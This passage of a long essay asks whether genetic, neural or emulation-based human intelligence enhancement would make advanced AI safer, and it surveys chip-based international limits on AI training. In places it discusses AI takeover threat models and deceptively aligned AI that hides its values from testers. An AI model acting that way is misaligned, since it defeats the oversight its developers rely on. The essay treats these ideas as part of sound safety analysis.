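Here *r* is the correlation. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that the factor √½, about 0.71, is needed because the genetic variance among siblings is only half that among unrelated people. The number *i* is how many standard deviations the best of a group is above the group's average, and it is 1.54 for a group of ten. With ten embryos the gain is 0.35 × 0.71 × 1.54 × 15, or between 5 and 6 points.

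Earlier estimates were lower because the polygenic scores were weaker. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo selection* estimated a gain of about 3 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos with the best score available in 2016, and at most 9 points with a perfect score based on common variants. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points.

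### Whether the scores work within a family

All this assumes that a score predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between strangers, which may not be true. People with high scores tend to have parents with high scores, who tend to have more education and money. Part of the score's accuracy among strangers comes from these family circumstances, which the embryos of one couple all share.

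*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* (Lin et al., 2025) tested this on non-identical twins from England and Wales. For general cognitive ability in adulthood, the score had a standardised effect of 0.30 among unrelated people but only 0.15 between twins. For adult height, the effect between twins was 87% of the effect among unrelated people. The large drop is therefore specific to cognitive and educational traits, and it would reduce the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 2.4 points.

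Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection, reports a more favourable result in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026). Its new score explains 16.4% of the variance on a reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, the effect fell only from 0.41 to 0.36. The test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck affects the results, and the same person's scores on two occasions correlate at only about 0.61. Correcting for this raises the within-family figure to 0.46, and combining it with a second, smaller sample gives 0.45.

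The correction is standard and appropriate here, because parents care about a child's ability, not the result of one short test. The score itself is harder to assess because Herasight kept its method secret for commercial reasons. The journal's editor warned that nobody can independently verify how much variance the score explains, and one of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless the company disclosed the method. Herasight found a similarly small loss within families for a second score, modelled on the same published study that Lin and colleagues used. The two groups' disagreement is therefore probably due more to the people they studied than to the secret method, but nobody has resolved it.

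The table applies the formula to both results and to the working figure of 0.35.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if *r* = 0.15 (Lin and colleagues) | Gain if *r* = 0.35 | Gain if *r* = 0.45 (Herasight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 points | 4.3 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 5.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 9.3 points | 12.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5.2 points | 12.0 points | 15.5 points |

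The top row is the realistic one for many couples, since a typical IVF cycle yields about five embryos, according to *Superbabies Putting the Pieces Together*. The expected gain is lower still because some embryos fail to implant. Couples without European ancestry can expect an even smaller gain. In a sample of American children, Herasight's score kept about 66% of its effect among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans.

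Having more embryos to choose from would increase the gain in intelligence, but going from ten to a thousand would only double it. The most likely source of so many embryos is in vitro gametogenesis, or growing eggs from stem cells. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly calls it a priority in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. About half a dozen companies, including Conception and Ovelle, are working on it. They would still need to test the eggs in monkeys, which would take a couple of years.

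### What parents can buy

Companies advertise larger numbers than these. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics, a start-up backed by Peter Thiel's venture fund, has a model that projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest predictions, the expected gain is about half of it, or 7 points, because without the test parents would have got an average embryo, not the worst one. That agrees with Herasight's figures but is about three times what Lin and colleagues' results imply.

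Herasight's standard product costs $50,000. A cheaper version covers only health, according to the discussion of *The Practical Guide to Superbabies* (2026) by the blogger GeneSmith. GeneSmith guesses that the gain in IQ might reach 9 or 10 points within a couple of years, but expects no company to approach the theoretical maximum soon, because that would take far more data than anyone is on track to collect.

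Even a good score leaves most of the variation in IQ between siblings unexplained. GeneSmith calculates that the IQs of one couple's possible children have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, and that knowing Herasight's prediction reduces this only to 9.3. A child predicted to be 6 points above the family's average would still have about a one-in-four chance of being below it.

Researchers at the University of Melbourne call the predictions "extremely uncertain" in *Want a tall, smart child?* and expect "perhaps a few IQ points". Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations have called the sale of such tests premature and reckless. Critics often object that nobody has followed selected embryos into adulthood. GeneSmith replies that ordinary siblings already provide the experiment, since chance decides which of the parents' variants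 each one inherits. That is a good answer about prediction, and it is why the sibling studies matter so much, but it doesn't show whether IVF and the testing have effects of their own.

The UK, Germany and France ban polygenic embryo selection, though with loopholes, while the United States regulates it lightly (Live Science, 2026).

Gains this small for each family could still matter across a whole population. If every child came from the best of ten embryos with *r* at 0.35, IQs above 160 would be about three and a half times as common. But nearly all children are conceived without IVF, and even then nobody would be much closer to seven SD.

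### Stronger selection and editing before birth

Benson-Tilsen says of germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many favourable variants, "This is the way that will work." The claim that it could add 50 points takes three steps:

1. A score that explains more than 12% of the variance correlates with IQ at more than √(1/9), or ⅓.
2. Suppose a laboratory can produce a cell whose polygenic score is 10 SD above average.
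3. The expected gain in intelligence is then more than 10 × ⅓, or 3.3 SD, which is 50 IQ points.

The second step requires very strong selection. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by only 1.1 SD (0.71 × 1.54), and choosing the best of a thousand raises it by 2.3 SD. The overview lists three ways to achieve larger gains.

**Editing** means changing variants one by one in stem cells with tools such as CRISPR. No known common variant explains more than 0.02% of the variance, and one that explains that much adds about 0.3 points per copy. A gain of 50 points would therefore take more than 160 successful edits even if every variant were that strong, and most are much weaker.

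**Chromosome selection** means assembling a genome from the best available chromosomes. Each parent has two copies of each chromosome and normally passes on a random mixture of them. Suppose for simplicity that a genome has 22 pairs of equal chromosomes. If a laboratory could take the higher-scoring copy of each pair from each parent, the child's score would rise by about 3.7 SD, more than three times the gain from choosing among ten embryos. Using more than two donors would raise it further.

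**Iterated meiotic selection** would put cells through repeated rounds of meiosis in a dish. Meiosis is the division that produces sperm and eggs, in which a cell mixes its two sets of chromosomes and passes on one set. After each round, a laboratory would keep the cells with the highest scores, fuse them in pairs and start again. Each round would stand in for a human generation, without the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen estimates that a gain of 10 SD would take a few months and cost very roughly $100,000, if someone first learns to induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in culture.

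Editing, unlike the other two methods, also requires knowing which variants affect intelligence. A polygenic score may include a variant only because people tend to inherit it together with a nearby one that does. Selecting a whole chromosome captures both, but editing only the first has no effect. The geneticist James Lee said in Genetic Literacy Project's *Could CRISPR gene editing design babies with superior intelligence?* (2016) that researchers had no reliable way to find the causal sites. *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), GeneSmith's case for editing embryos, treats knowledge of these sites as largely sufficient and the lack of a safe, reliable editing method as the obstacle.

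### What an extra 50 points would amount to

A gain of 50 points would take an otherwise average child about halfway to the target. Raising such children's average to seven SD with the same score would take about 20 SD of selection. But if a large group of children averaged 3.3 SD above today's mean, and their other genes and circumstances varied as much as other people's, about one in 20,000 would reach seven SD. That is tens of millions of times the present rate, though producing five such people would still take about 100,000 births. Better scores or exceptionally able parents would reduce the number of births needed.

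These calculations assume that genetic effects keep adding up far beyond anything researchers have observed. Lin and colleagues found no sign that the score's effect on cognitive traits changes at either end of the existing range, but nobody alive has a score 10 SD above the mean. Variants that each help a little may work through the same mechanism, so having some makes the rest redundant. Others might shift resources from one brain function to another, and hundreds of such shifts could leave a brain unbalanced.

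Within the normal range, there is little sign of the hidden drawbacks that Algernon's law might suggest. In *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, children with higher polygenic scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and fewer psychotic-like experiences, and no more autistic traits. The study compared unrelated children, so family circumstances may explain part of the pattern.

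### The unsolved step

To become a healthy baby, a cell needs the right epigenetic state as well as the right genome. The epigenetic state is the pattern of chemical marks on a cell's DNA and its packaging that determines which genes are active. It is very different in a skin cell, a stem cell and a fertilised egg. Sperm and eggs acquire their marks in the testes and ovaries, and for some genes the embryo needs one copy marked as the father's and the other as the mother's. A cell that has spent months in a dish will not have the right pattern, and an embryo made from it may die or develop abnormally.

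Benson-Tilsen calls epigenetic correction "the main bottleneck" because scientists don't fully know which epigenetic states lead to healthy development or how to put a given cell into such a state. A possible shortcut is to take chromosomes directly from natural sperm, eggs or newly fertilised eggs, which already have the right epigenetic marks. This suits chromosome selection better than methods that require growing cells in culture for a long time.

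Germline engineering is also the most politically contentious method, and the child, unlike an adult volunteer, can't consent. It faces tighter legal limits than embryo selection. In 2018, He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. In 2015, the US Congress began using an annual funding condition to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve deliberately modified embryos.

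Companies are pursuing the technology anyway. GeneSmith runs a start-up working on multiplex editing, which makes many changes to a genome at once. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that a "superbabies" start-up was seeking money for gene editing. The ethicist Laurie Zoloth warned Bloomberg that there are "safer ways to avoid having a child with a genetic disease" (*Prof. Laurie Zoloth on 'Superbabies' for Bloomberg*, University of Chicago Divinity School, 2025). Even Anomaly, of Herasight, whose business would benefit, says in SynBioBeta that multiplex editing "may be quite a few years away".

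### The years a child needs to grow up

Every method that works before birth has a delay that no laboratory can shorten, because the child has to grow up. A baby conceived at the end of 2026 will turn 18 in 2045. Exceptionally able people can start research at about that age, as John von Neumann did when he published his first mathematical paper at 18. Most researchers start closer to 25.

Embryo selection is delayed only by the time the children take to grow up. Germline engineering also requires solving the epigenetic problem first. The enhancement advocate kman thinks it will quite likely work within the next couple of decades. The first children would turn 18 in about 2055 if it became safe enough to use in ten years, or in about 2065 if that took twenty. Caution would add more time, because a responsible clinic would want to see that a few such children were healthy before helping thousands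 of parents have them.

Benson-Tilsen acknowledges the delay but says "we probably have time". GeneSmith thinks this path is quite unlikely to pay off before somebody builds a digital superintelligence.

### Editing the brains of adults

Adult gene editing would put favourable variants into the brain cells of living people. This would avoid the wait, since existing researchers could be the patients. The best-known case for it is *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (GeneSmith and kman, 2023).

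The main obstacle is getting the editing machinery into brain cells. The manager of a laboratory that engineers immune cells commented in the essay's discussion thread that choosing and making the edits were relatively easy, and that the hard part was delivering the machinery inside a living body "with any kind of scale or efficiency". Laboratories can edit immune cells in a dish and return them to the body, but nobody can do that with a brain. The editing tools also damage DNA, which matters more as the number of edits grows.

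Editing genes in adults would also have a smaller benefit than editing them before birth. Many of the relevant genes act while the brain is developing and are no longer active in adults. Adults are also past the periods when children learn most easily, and many of their cells would never receive the edits. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a gain of 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

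In 2026, kman called the 2023 essay "very overly optimistic". Kman now thinks the plan cannot work without big breakthroughs in both editing and delivery, and that a small project is unlikely to make progress on them. Kman still wants a very large effort to achieve them, and is starting an organisation that will spend its first year mapping possible routes to adult enhancement.

GeneSmith's example of the current state of the art in gene editing is Verve-102, a treatment that switches off one gene in the liver to lower cholesterol. Raising intelligence this way would require hundreds of changes in the brain, which is much harder to reach, and nobody has a credible estimate of when that could be done.

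### Connecting brains to computers or to each other

A brain–computer interface uses electrodes to read signals from neurons or send signals to them. Companies are developing implants that let paralysed people control a computer. These implants restore a lost ability, but they wouldn't necessarily help a healthy person think better. Benson-Tilsen's main doubt is about the computer's side of the connection, because nobody knows how to write a program that transforms neural signals in a way that helps with a hard philosophical problem.

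Connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue avoids the need for such a program, because neurons organise themselves around useful connections. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. Since this wiring uses a lot of space and energy, its larger share in humans suggests that fast communication between distant regions is important for thinking. Implants could add more of this communication by linking several regions of one brain electronically. They might instead link two people's brains, or connect a person to neurons grown in a dish.

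A brain implant would probably need more than a million connections to greatly improve one person's problem-solving, but when Benson-Tilsen wrote in 2024, implants offered fewer than 10,000. Neuralink's first human implant, in January 2024, had 1,024 electrodes. Reaching a million from there would take ten doublings, or twenty years if the number doubles every two years. Linking two people's brains might need only a hundredth as many connections and so become feasible much sooner, but it is unclear whether two linked people would solve harder problems than two people who talk to each other.

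Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. Researchers call the number killed for each one recorded the butcher number. A patient with a few hundred electrodes can tolerate this damage, but it becomes dangerous with millions. Electrodes also don't reproduce the two-way signaling of real synapses, which may be important for learning.

Surgeons could also transplant neurons into an adult brain. Benson-Tilsen considers adding more than 100 million. There is some evidence that clumps of human brain tissue can integrate into the brains of mice. But nobody can yet grow high-quality neurons for this, and the extra cells might not help if communication between brain regions limits thinking.

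### Emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation would start from a scan of an adult's brain, so nobody would have to wait for a child to grow up. Scanning has the clearest milestones. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out most of what the neurons do. Scientists partly understand what happens inside a neuron in less than a second, but Benson-Tilsen points out that they know little about processes lasting more than about five seconds. Thinking and learning depend on these slower processes, and few people working on emulation study them.

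Researchers also can't easily tell whether they are making progress. Testing the whole system would be extremely expensive, and it is hard to say how an isolated part should behave. There is no reliable estimate of the delay, but nothing suggests that it is shorter than for germline engineering.

Partial success at brain emulation may be worse than failure, because a simulation that captured how the brain learns but not a particular person's mind would be a major advance in AI, and it could grow larger than a human brain. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that emulation carries a much higher risk of value drift than the other methods, and prefers to start from a normal human brain and modify it.

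### Tools for thinking

People have long extended their minds without changing their brains. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes devices such as the printing press and the search engine, mental techniques such as mathematical proof, and forms of organisation that let many people think together, such as Git, a system that lets programmers combine their changes to the same code.

Thinking tools don't require surgery or waiting for a new generation to grow up, so people could start using them almost immediately. But their designers can't see the mental activity they want to improve. A programmer can inspect a faulty program line by line, whereas a philosopher who has a good idea usually can't say how it came about, so nobody else can copy or repair the method. Techniques that work for one person or research group often fail for another.

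Benson-Tilsen dismissed large language models as a route to enhancement with a single "no" in 2024, before AI systems could supply proofs of the kind Kosoy and Pathak used. Such systems let a researcher produce more in a week, but they don't make the researcher better at judging whether a definition of human values has left something out, which is the kind of problem Benson-Tilsen wants more intelligent people to solve.

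### Money

Private investors fund embryo selection, which already has customers. Work aimed at much larger gains depends more on philanthropy, and little philanthropic money is available. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants with money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, held its first themed round for human self-enhancement and empowerment. It planned to distribute $2–4 million, about a tenth of the $20–40 million it expected to give across all its 2026 rounds. Applications closed on 8 July, with recommendations due by the end of November.

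Together, 40 to 80 couples buying Herasight's standard product would spend the same amount. The round also has to cover every kind of enhancement, including philosophical work on how people should use it. Benson-Tilsen, one of its recommenders, is most interested in reproductive genetics, particularly the epigenetics of sperm and eggs. Anyone seeking Benson-Tilsen's support for brain emulation would first have to show that it is safe.

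## Would more intelligent humans make advanced AI safer?

Suppose one of these methods works, and a few thousand people grow up far better at solving hard problems than anyone alive today. They might make AI safer, or they might build dangerous AI sooner. Supporters of the enhancement path expect them to make it safer, for four reasons:

1. Alignment needs ideas that nobody now alive seems able to supply in time.
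2. Developers may get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, so they will have to foresee problems instead of learning from failures.
3. More intelligent people would have better ideas and more foresight.
4. They would start with human values, so nobody would have to align them first.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on foresight

The best-known supporters are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the race to superintelligence stopped. They set out their case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They worry that humans' confidence that they have solved alignment would be poor evidence that they have, though they don't think the problem is unsolvable. Thinking you can turn lead into gold ought to feel different from knowing the nuclear physics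 that does it, but medieval alchemists couldn't tell the difference. The world survived the alchemists' mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect it to survive a similar mistake about superintelligence.

Their example of what is needed is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from little evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising. Such people would still make mistakes but would no longer be systematically overconfident about unfamiliar problems.

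Soares explains in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) why developers may get only one attempt at aligning advanced AI. If a country considering Bob for dictator first made him mock dictator of a town, his good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople could still throw him out. Tests on an AI that can't yet seize power have the same weakness. Developers need a theory of the AI's mind to predict what it would do once it could, and the theory has to be right the first time they rely on it. Even a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, as Newton's mechanics would if used to steer a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. An incrementalist can answer that each weaker system teaches developers something about the next. That reduces the foresight they need, but they still have to move to the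 first system that could really take over.

AI might supply the missing ideas instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best humans would be capable enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its proposals. The first objection looks weaker now that AI systems have settled famous mathematical problems without taking over. The second has held up better, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a plan for superintelligence leaves out something people value.

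Soares was once less enthusiastic about enhancement. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) reviews about a dozen proposals for dealing with the problem that an AI's abilities may suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment does not. Soares wrote of enhancement, "I doubt we have the time, but sure, go for superbabies", and considered it as dignified as any other way of avoiding the problem. By January 2024, according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and Yudkowsky thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability and should enhance itself first. They don't expect enhanced researchers to win a race against AI companies, so their plan starts with shutting those companies down.

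### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen had taken it for granted that more intelligence would be good for humanity, until several people asked whether it would just produce more people to build dangerous AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, an essay of November 2025, is the first half of the answer. (The title stands for human intelligence amplification and existential risk.)

Benson-Tilsen's quickest argument uses the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to expose bias towards the status quo. Anyone who objects to raising some quantity has to say whether lowering it would be better. If they think not, they must believe that the present level is about the best one, and they should explain why. Benson-Tilsen doubts that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and finds it implausible that today's level is ideal. Raising intelligence would therefore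 probably reduce the risk, although Benson-Tilsen doesn't claim to have proved it.

The step about lowering intelligence is less obvious than it looks. People not intelligent enough to invent computer chips would be in no danger from AI. Lowering intelligence today would slow both the people who build AI and those who try to make it safe, and the dispute is about which effect would matter more.

Benson-Tilsen's sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026), collects reasons to think that enhancement would do harm. One is that laws, professions and customs have adapted to people as they are, so the present level of intelligence might be best, at least for a while. Regulators can more or less follow what today's researchers are doing, notice when they lie and punish them. Much abler researchers might stay ahead of regulators, as tax evaders and media pirates sometimes do. This is a good reason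 to raise intelligence slowly, but not to keep it at its present level for ever.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the patient afterwards. People who only want a powerful AI can also learn from repeated failures, while people who want a safe one may not survive their first serious error. Extra understanding should therefore contribute more to safety than to harm. Benson-Tilsen adds that if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, people would have less reason to gamble on AI. They would still have some reason, because companies can copy an AI and run it overnight for the price of electricity, which they can't do with a person.

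### Faster AI research

Benson-Tilsen does not believe every argument in the sequel, but says that some of them give "real pause". One is that greater intelligence could also speed up AI development, which needs ideas too. Benson-Tilsen divides capability research into "Red", the well-funded work of running proven methods on a huge scale, and "Blue", the search for new designs. More intelligence would speed up Blue research more directly, because Blue research depends on difficult ideas more than on money or chips. Blue research is also harder to regulate, since people can do it with ordinary computers and conversation. Red research would gain less directly, but talented people can get high salaries and status by doing it.

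Alignment research might benefit less from more intelligent researchers than capability research would. Capability researchers can see whether an idea works, combine it with other ideas and divide the work among many people. Alignment researchers can't yet study the systems that worry them most, and much of their progress is learning that some approach is hopeless. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the P versus NP problem in computer science, where researchers have proved that whole classes of argument can't settle the question, and newcomers have to learn these results before they can contribute. Alignment also requires patience, humility and a readiness to find flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ predicts less well than it predicts technical skill.

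Even if enhancement sped up alignment and capability research equally, that wouldn't be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment needs another 30 years of work at the present pace and unaligned superintelligence needs 10. If enhancement doubles the pace of both, they need 15 years and 5, so unaligned superintelligence still arrives first, and the disaster comes five years sooner. With these numbers, alignment finishes first only if enhancement speeds it up more than three times as much as it speeds up capability research. The surgeon example shows that good outcomes need more ideas, not that each extra thinker would produce more of them, so it doesn't show that enhancement would favor alignment this much.

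These numbers are based on the race continuing. If governments had already stopped large-scale AI development, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, enhanced alignment researchers would be competing mainly with whatever Blue research continued in secret. That would help a great deal, but the ban would have to stop exceptionally able people from evading it.

### Whether abler people would see the danger

Benson-Tilsen hopes that they wouldn't want to evade it. Someone who understands exponential growth well can quickly tell from the first thousand cases of a new disease how soon it will become dangerous. Sufficiently able AI researchers might likewise recognise that they were building something lethal, and hardly any of them want to die. Their warnings would also be harder to dismiss. Researchers can now tell themselves that their critics don't understand AI, but that would be difficult if the critics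 were clearly better at AI research than they were.

Experience so far is not encouraging. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that several million living people have IQs above 145, observed that almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI, and concluded that intelligence adds surprisingly little to strategic competence. That conclusion is hasty, because most of those people have other work and have never looked closely at the question. But AI researchers have more reason to look, and Benson-Tilsen concedes that people keep joining the field despite plenty of warnings.

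The hope also depends on the danger being as clear as Benson-Tilsen thinks it is. Both essays assume that anyone who builds artificial general intelligence before solving alignment will kill everybody. The six people who wrote up Plan C put the risk of takeover under that plan anywhere from about 20% to 70%. More intelligent forecasters might agree more closely, but nobody knows what figure they would settle on. A researcher who was sure the risk was 20% might still go ahead if a less careful rival was about to do the same.

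Good judgement may not come with a higher IQ. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Enhancement programmes would raise what they could measure, so they could make people more capable without making them wiser. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) cites studies in which more intelligent people made more consistent choices and came closer to the economist's model of rational decisions under uncertainty. This is good judgement only in a narrow sense, because it helps people pursue a goal but doesn't guarantee that they choose a good one.

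### Who would be enhanced

The two cases for enhancement concern different people. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "crack team" of visibly altruistic people whose intelligence rises slowly and who work in a carefully designed institution. They call it entirely reasonable to worry that such a team might seize power, and consider the problem difficult but easier than aligning an AI that nobody understands.

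Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone, because restricting it to good people seems "largely infeasible" as well as ethically fraught. There is also a safety argument for wide access. Most people don't want anyone to build dangerous AI, and making everyone more capable also helps this majority restrain the few who try. If only a minority can get enhancement, that minority may escape restraint or stop sharing the majority's morals.

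Access would probably be narrow at first, regardless of intent, because embryo selection for intelligence already costs tens of thousands of dollars. Benson-Tilsen worries that the first large group of enhanced people might form a close community, make the same mistakes and fail to correct one another. The public might trust them too much, and they might persuade people to let them build superintelligence. A selected team makes this danger worse, while open access produces more people whom AI companies can recruit, so every version of the proposal carries at least one of these risks.

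### Human values as a starting point

Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned", since even the most intelligent share the basic social motives of everyone else. A commenter on Kosoy's *AI Alignment Metastrategy* objected that humans are not aligned with one another, giving Stalin and the citizens of Russia as an example. The commenter argued that people of similar ability cooperate when they receive a decent salary and the police can deal with those who cheat. An AI much more capable than everyone else would have to care only about what others want to remain safe, which the commenter considered a higher standard than sainthood.

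Carlsmith similarly warns against assuming that enhanced humans would be safe if they had the same opportunities for takeover as an advanced AI. He argues that instrumental convergence, the usual reason to expect AI systems to seek power, applies to human goals too. People feel comfortable with one another's motives largely because society limits what any individual can do, and there is no reassuring record of humans who could have taken over and declined. He adds that humans may be fairly nice, but they don't readily let others correct them or switch them off.

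Experiments on cooperation fit this view. Proto and colleagues sorted people into groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise similar, then had pairs within each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both cheated. A player who cheated a cooperative partner earned 50 and left the partner with 12. Cheating therefore gained a player 2 units at once but lost them 23 in every later round if the partner stopped cooperating. Higher intelligence greatly increased cooperation in the long run.

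The effect of intelligence on cooperation depends on whether people expect to keep interacting. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* (2017) reports that the more intelligent groups did not cooperate more in the early rounds, and that the groups did not differ significantly when the game was likely to end sooner. It also describes research by Yamagishi and colleagues that linked higher IQ to self-interested choices, perhaps only when people expected no later consequences.

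Knowing about differences in ability can also do harm. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024), players cooperated less when they were told about one another's intelligence, because the more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. In a computer simulation reported in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (2012), average cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma fell somewhat as intelligence rose, and its range widened.

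These results suggest that intelligence helps people recognise when cooperation is in their interest. They are mildly reassuring about enhanced people who live under ordinary laws among others of similar ability, but they don't extrapolate well to a group that could take power permanently. The human players were within the normal range of ability, the stakes were small, and a cheated partner could retaliate in the next round, which a group that could take power permanently would not have to fear.

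### Value drift

Enhancement might also cause value drift, a gradual or unnoticed change in what a person, society or AI cares about. Kosoy accepts that unenhanced humans are an aligned starting point, but compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that a change in one place has unexpected effects elsewhere. A change that greatly raises someone's intelligence could also alter their values in ways that are critical and hard to detect. The enhanced person would have a reason to hide the new values, just as a deceptively aligned AI does. Kosoy fears that, at worst, people could hand the future to "superintelligent psychopaths".

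Yudkowsky and Soares answer that modestly smarter humans would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else. People also have some chance of telling who is kind, but they have learned to do this with people about as clever as themselves, and a much cleverer person could fool them more easily. If an adult were enhanced, friends could at least compare the person before and after, which isn't possible for a child enhanced before birth.

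A commenter on Kosoy's essay offered a more limited defence, arguing that the danger should be minimal as long as enhancement itself doesn't shift people's values and one of two conditions holds. Either nobody is raised more than a few standard deviations above today's average, or enhancement is slow enough to spread through the population. The argument is persuasive within those limits, because people three or four standard deviations above average already exist and live under the same laws as everyone else. The genetic methods also rely mostly on variants that healthy people already carry, although nobody has carried so many of them at once.

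Gains this small may not be enough for the enhancement path. The critic who brought up Stalin expected serious danger only from people who could reliably outwit the police, and wanted to see crime records for people with IQs of 200 to 250, at least seven SD above average. Benson-Tilsen's target is also seven SD. The hope that enhanced people will have ideas nobody has now depends on their being unlike anyone alive today, but the reassurance about their values assumes they will be similar to people we already know. Staying within the known range would still produce many more people as able as today's best researchers. That would be enough if alignment research is short of such people, but not if the problem is too hard for them.

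Smaller gains in intelligence could even speed up capability research more than alignment research. Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment benefits mainly from extremely intelligent people, while capability research also benefits from people who are only somewhat more intelligent than average. If so, ten extra IQ points for a million children might do more for AI companies than for anyone trying to make AI safe.

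### Why emulations are the most worrying

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen explains why value drift is most likely in whole brain emulation. Much of what people care about depends on structures beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer. These structures are more varied than the cortex, so modeling them accurately would take considerably more work. A project could therefore reproduce a person's reasoning accurately before it reproduced what they care about. Engineers would also fill gaps in the emulation with whatever seemed to work, so some of its character would come from that process instead of from a human childhood.

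An error in an emulation would also matter more, because a fast emulation with many copies could gain the kind of power that makes Carlsmith doubt human motives. He counts an emulation as enhanced human labour only if it is faithful enough to preserve human motives, and notes that it would also have to keep them over time. He classifies a less faithful emulation as a kind of AI. He even thinks that giving an AI good motives could be easier than making an emulation with the right ones, because developers work much more actively on shaping AI systems' motives.

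In *AI as a science*, Soares nevertheless gave uploading, another name for emulation, as an example of a better route than AI. He called it "also fraught with peril", but expected its perils to be easier to overcome. A commenter called jdp replied that anyone who distrusts AI because nobody can fully analyse how it works should also distrust uploads and people with IQs above 300. This argument applies well to an emulation that engineers patched until it seemed to work, but less well to a child with an unusual combination of common genes, whose brain would grow in the same way as every other human brain.

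## International agreements to slow or halt AI development

The theory-first and enhancement paths both need years in which nobody builds a superintelligence, and only governments could secure that much time. One government acting alone would gain little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused but everyone else continued, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Most proposals therefore start with a deal between the US and China and extend it to the rest of the world.

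### Why chips are the usual lever

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track algorithms, which people can copy in seconds. The chips that train leading AI models are expensive physical objects, and developers need thousands of them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, describes computing power as one of the most promising places to check what developers do, mainly because they cannot build frontier AI without it.

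*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that very few firms can make advanced AI chips. ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Governments could track every new chip by putting inspectors in a handful of factories, and could stop production there if they had to.

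Most of the chips are also easy to find. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies, so nobody would have to search people's laptops.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, inspectors must make sure that monitored chips aren't used for anything forbidden, that every new chip is monitored, and that no existing chips stay hidden. These checks offer protection only as long as dangerous AI requires many chips.

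### The agreement drafted at MIRI

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement to postpone superintelligence until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades. The US and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into a model:

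- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

The ban would have covered models already public in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models, because the draft restricts training much more than use. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting them too high could be fatal.

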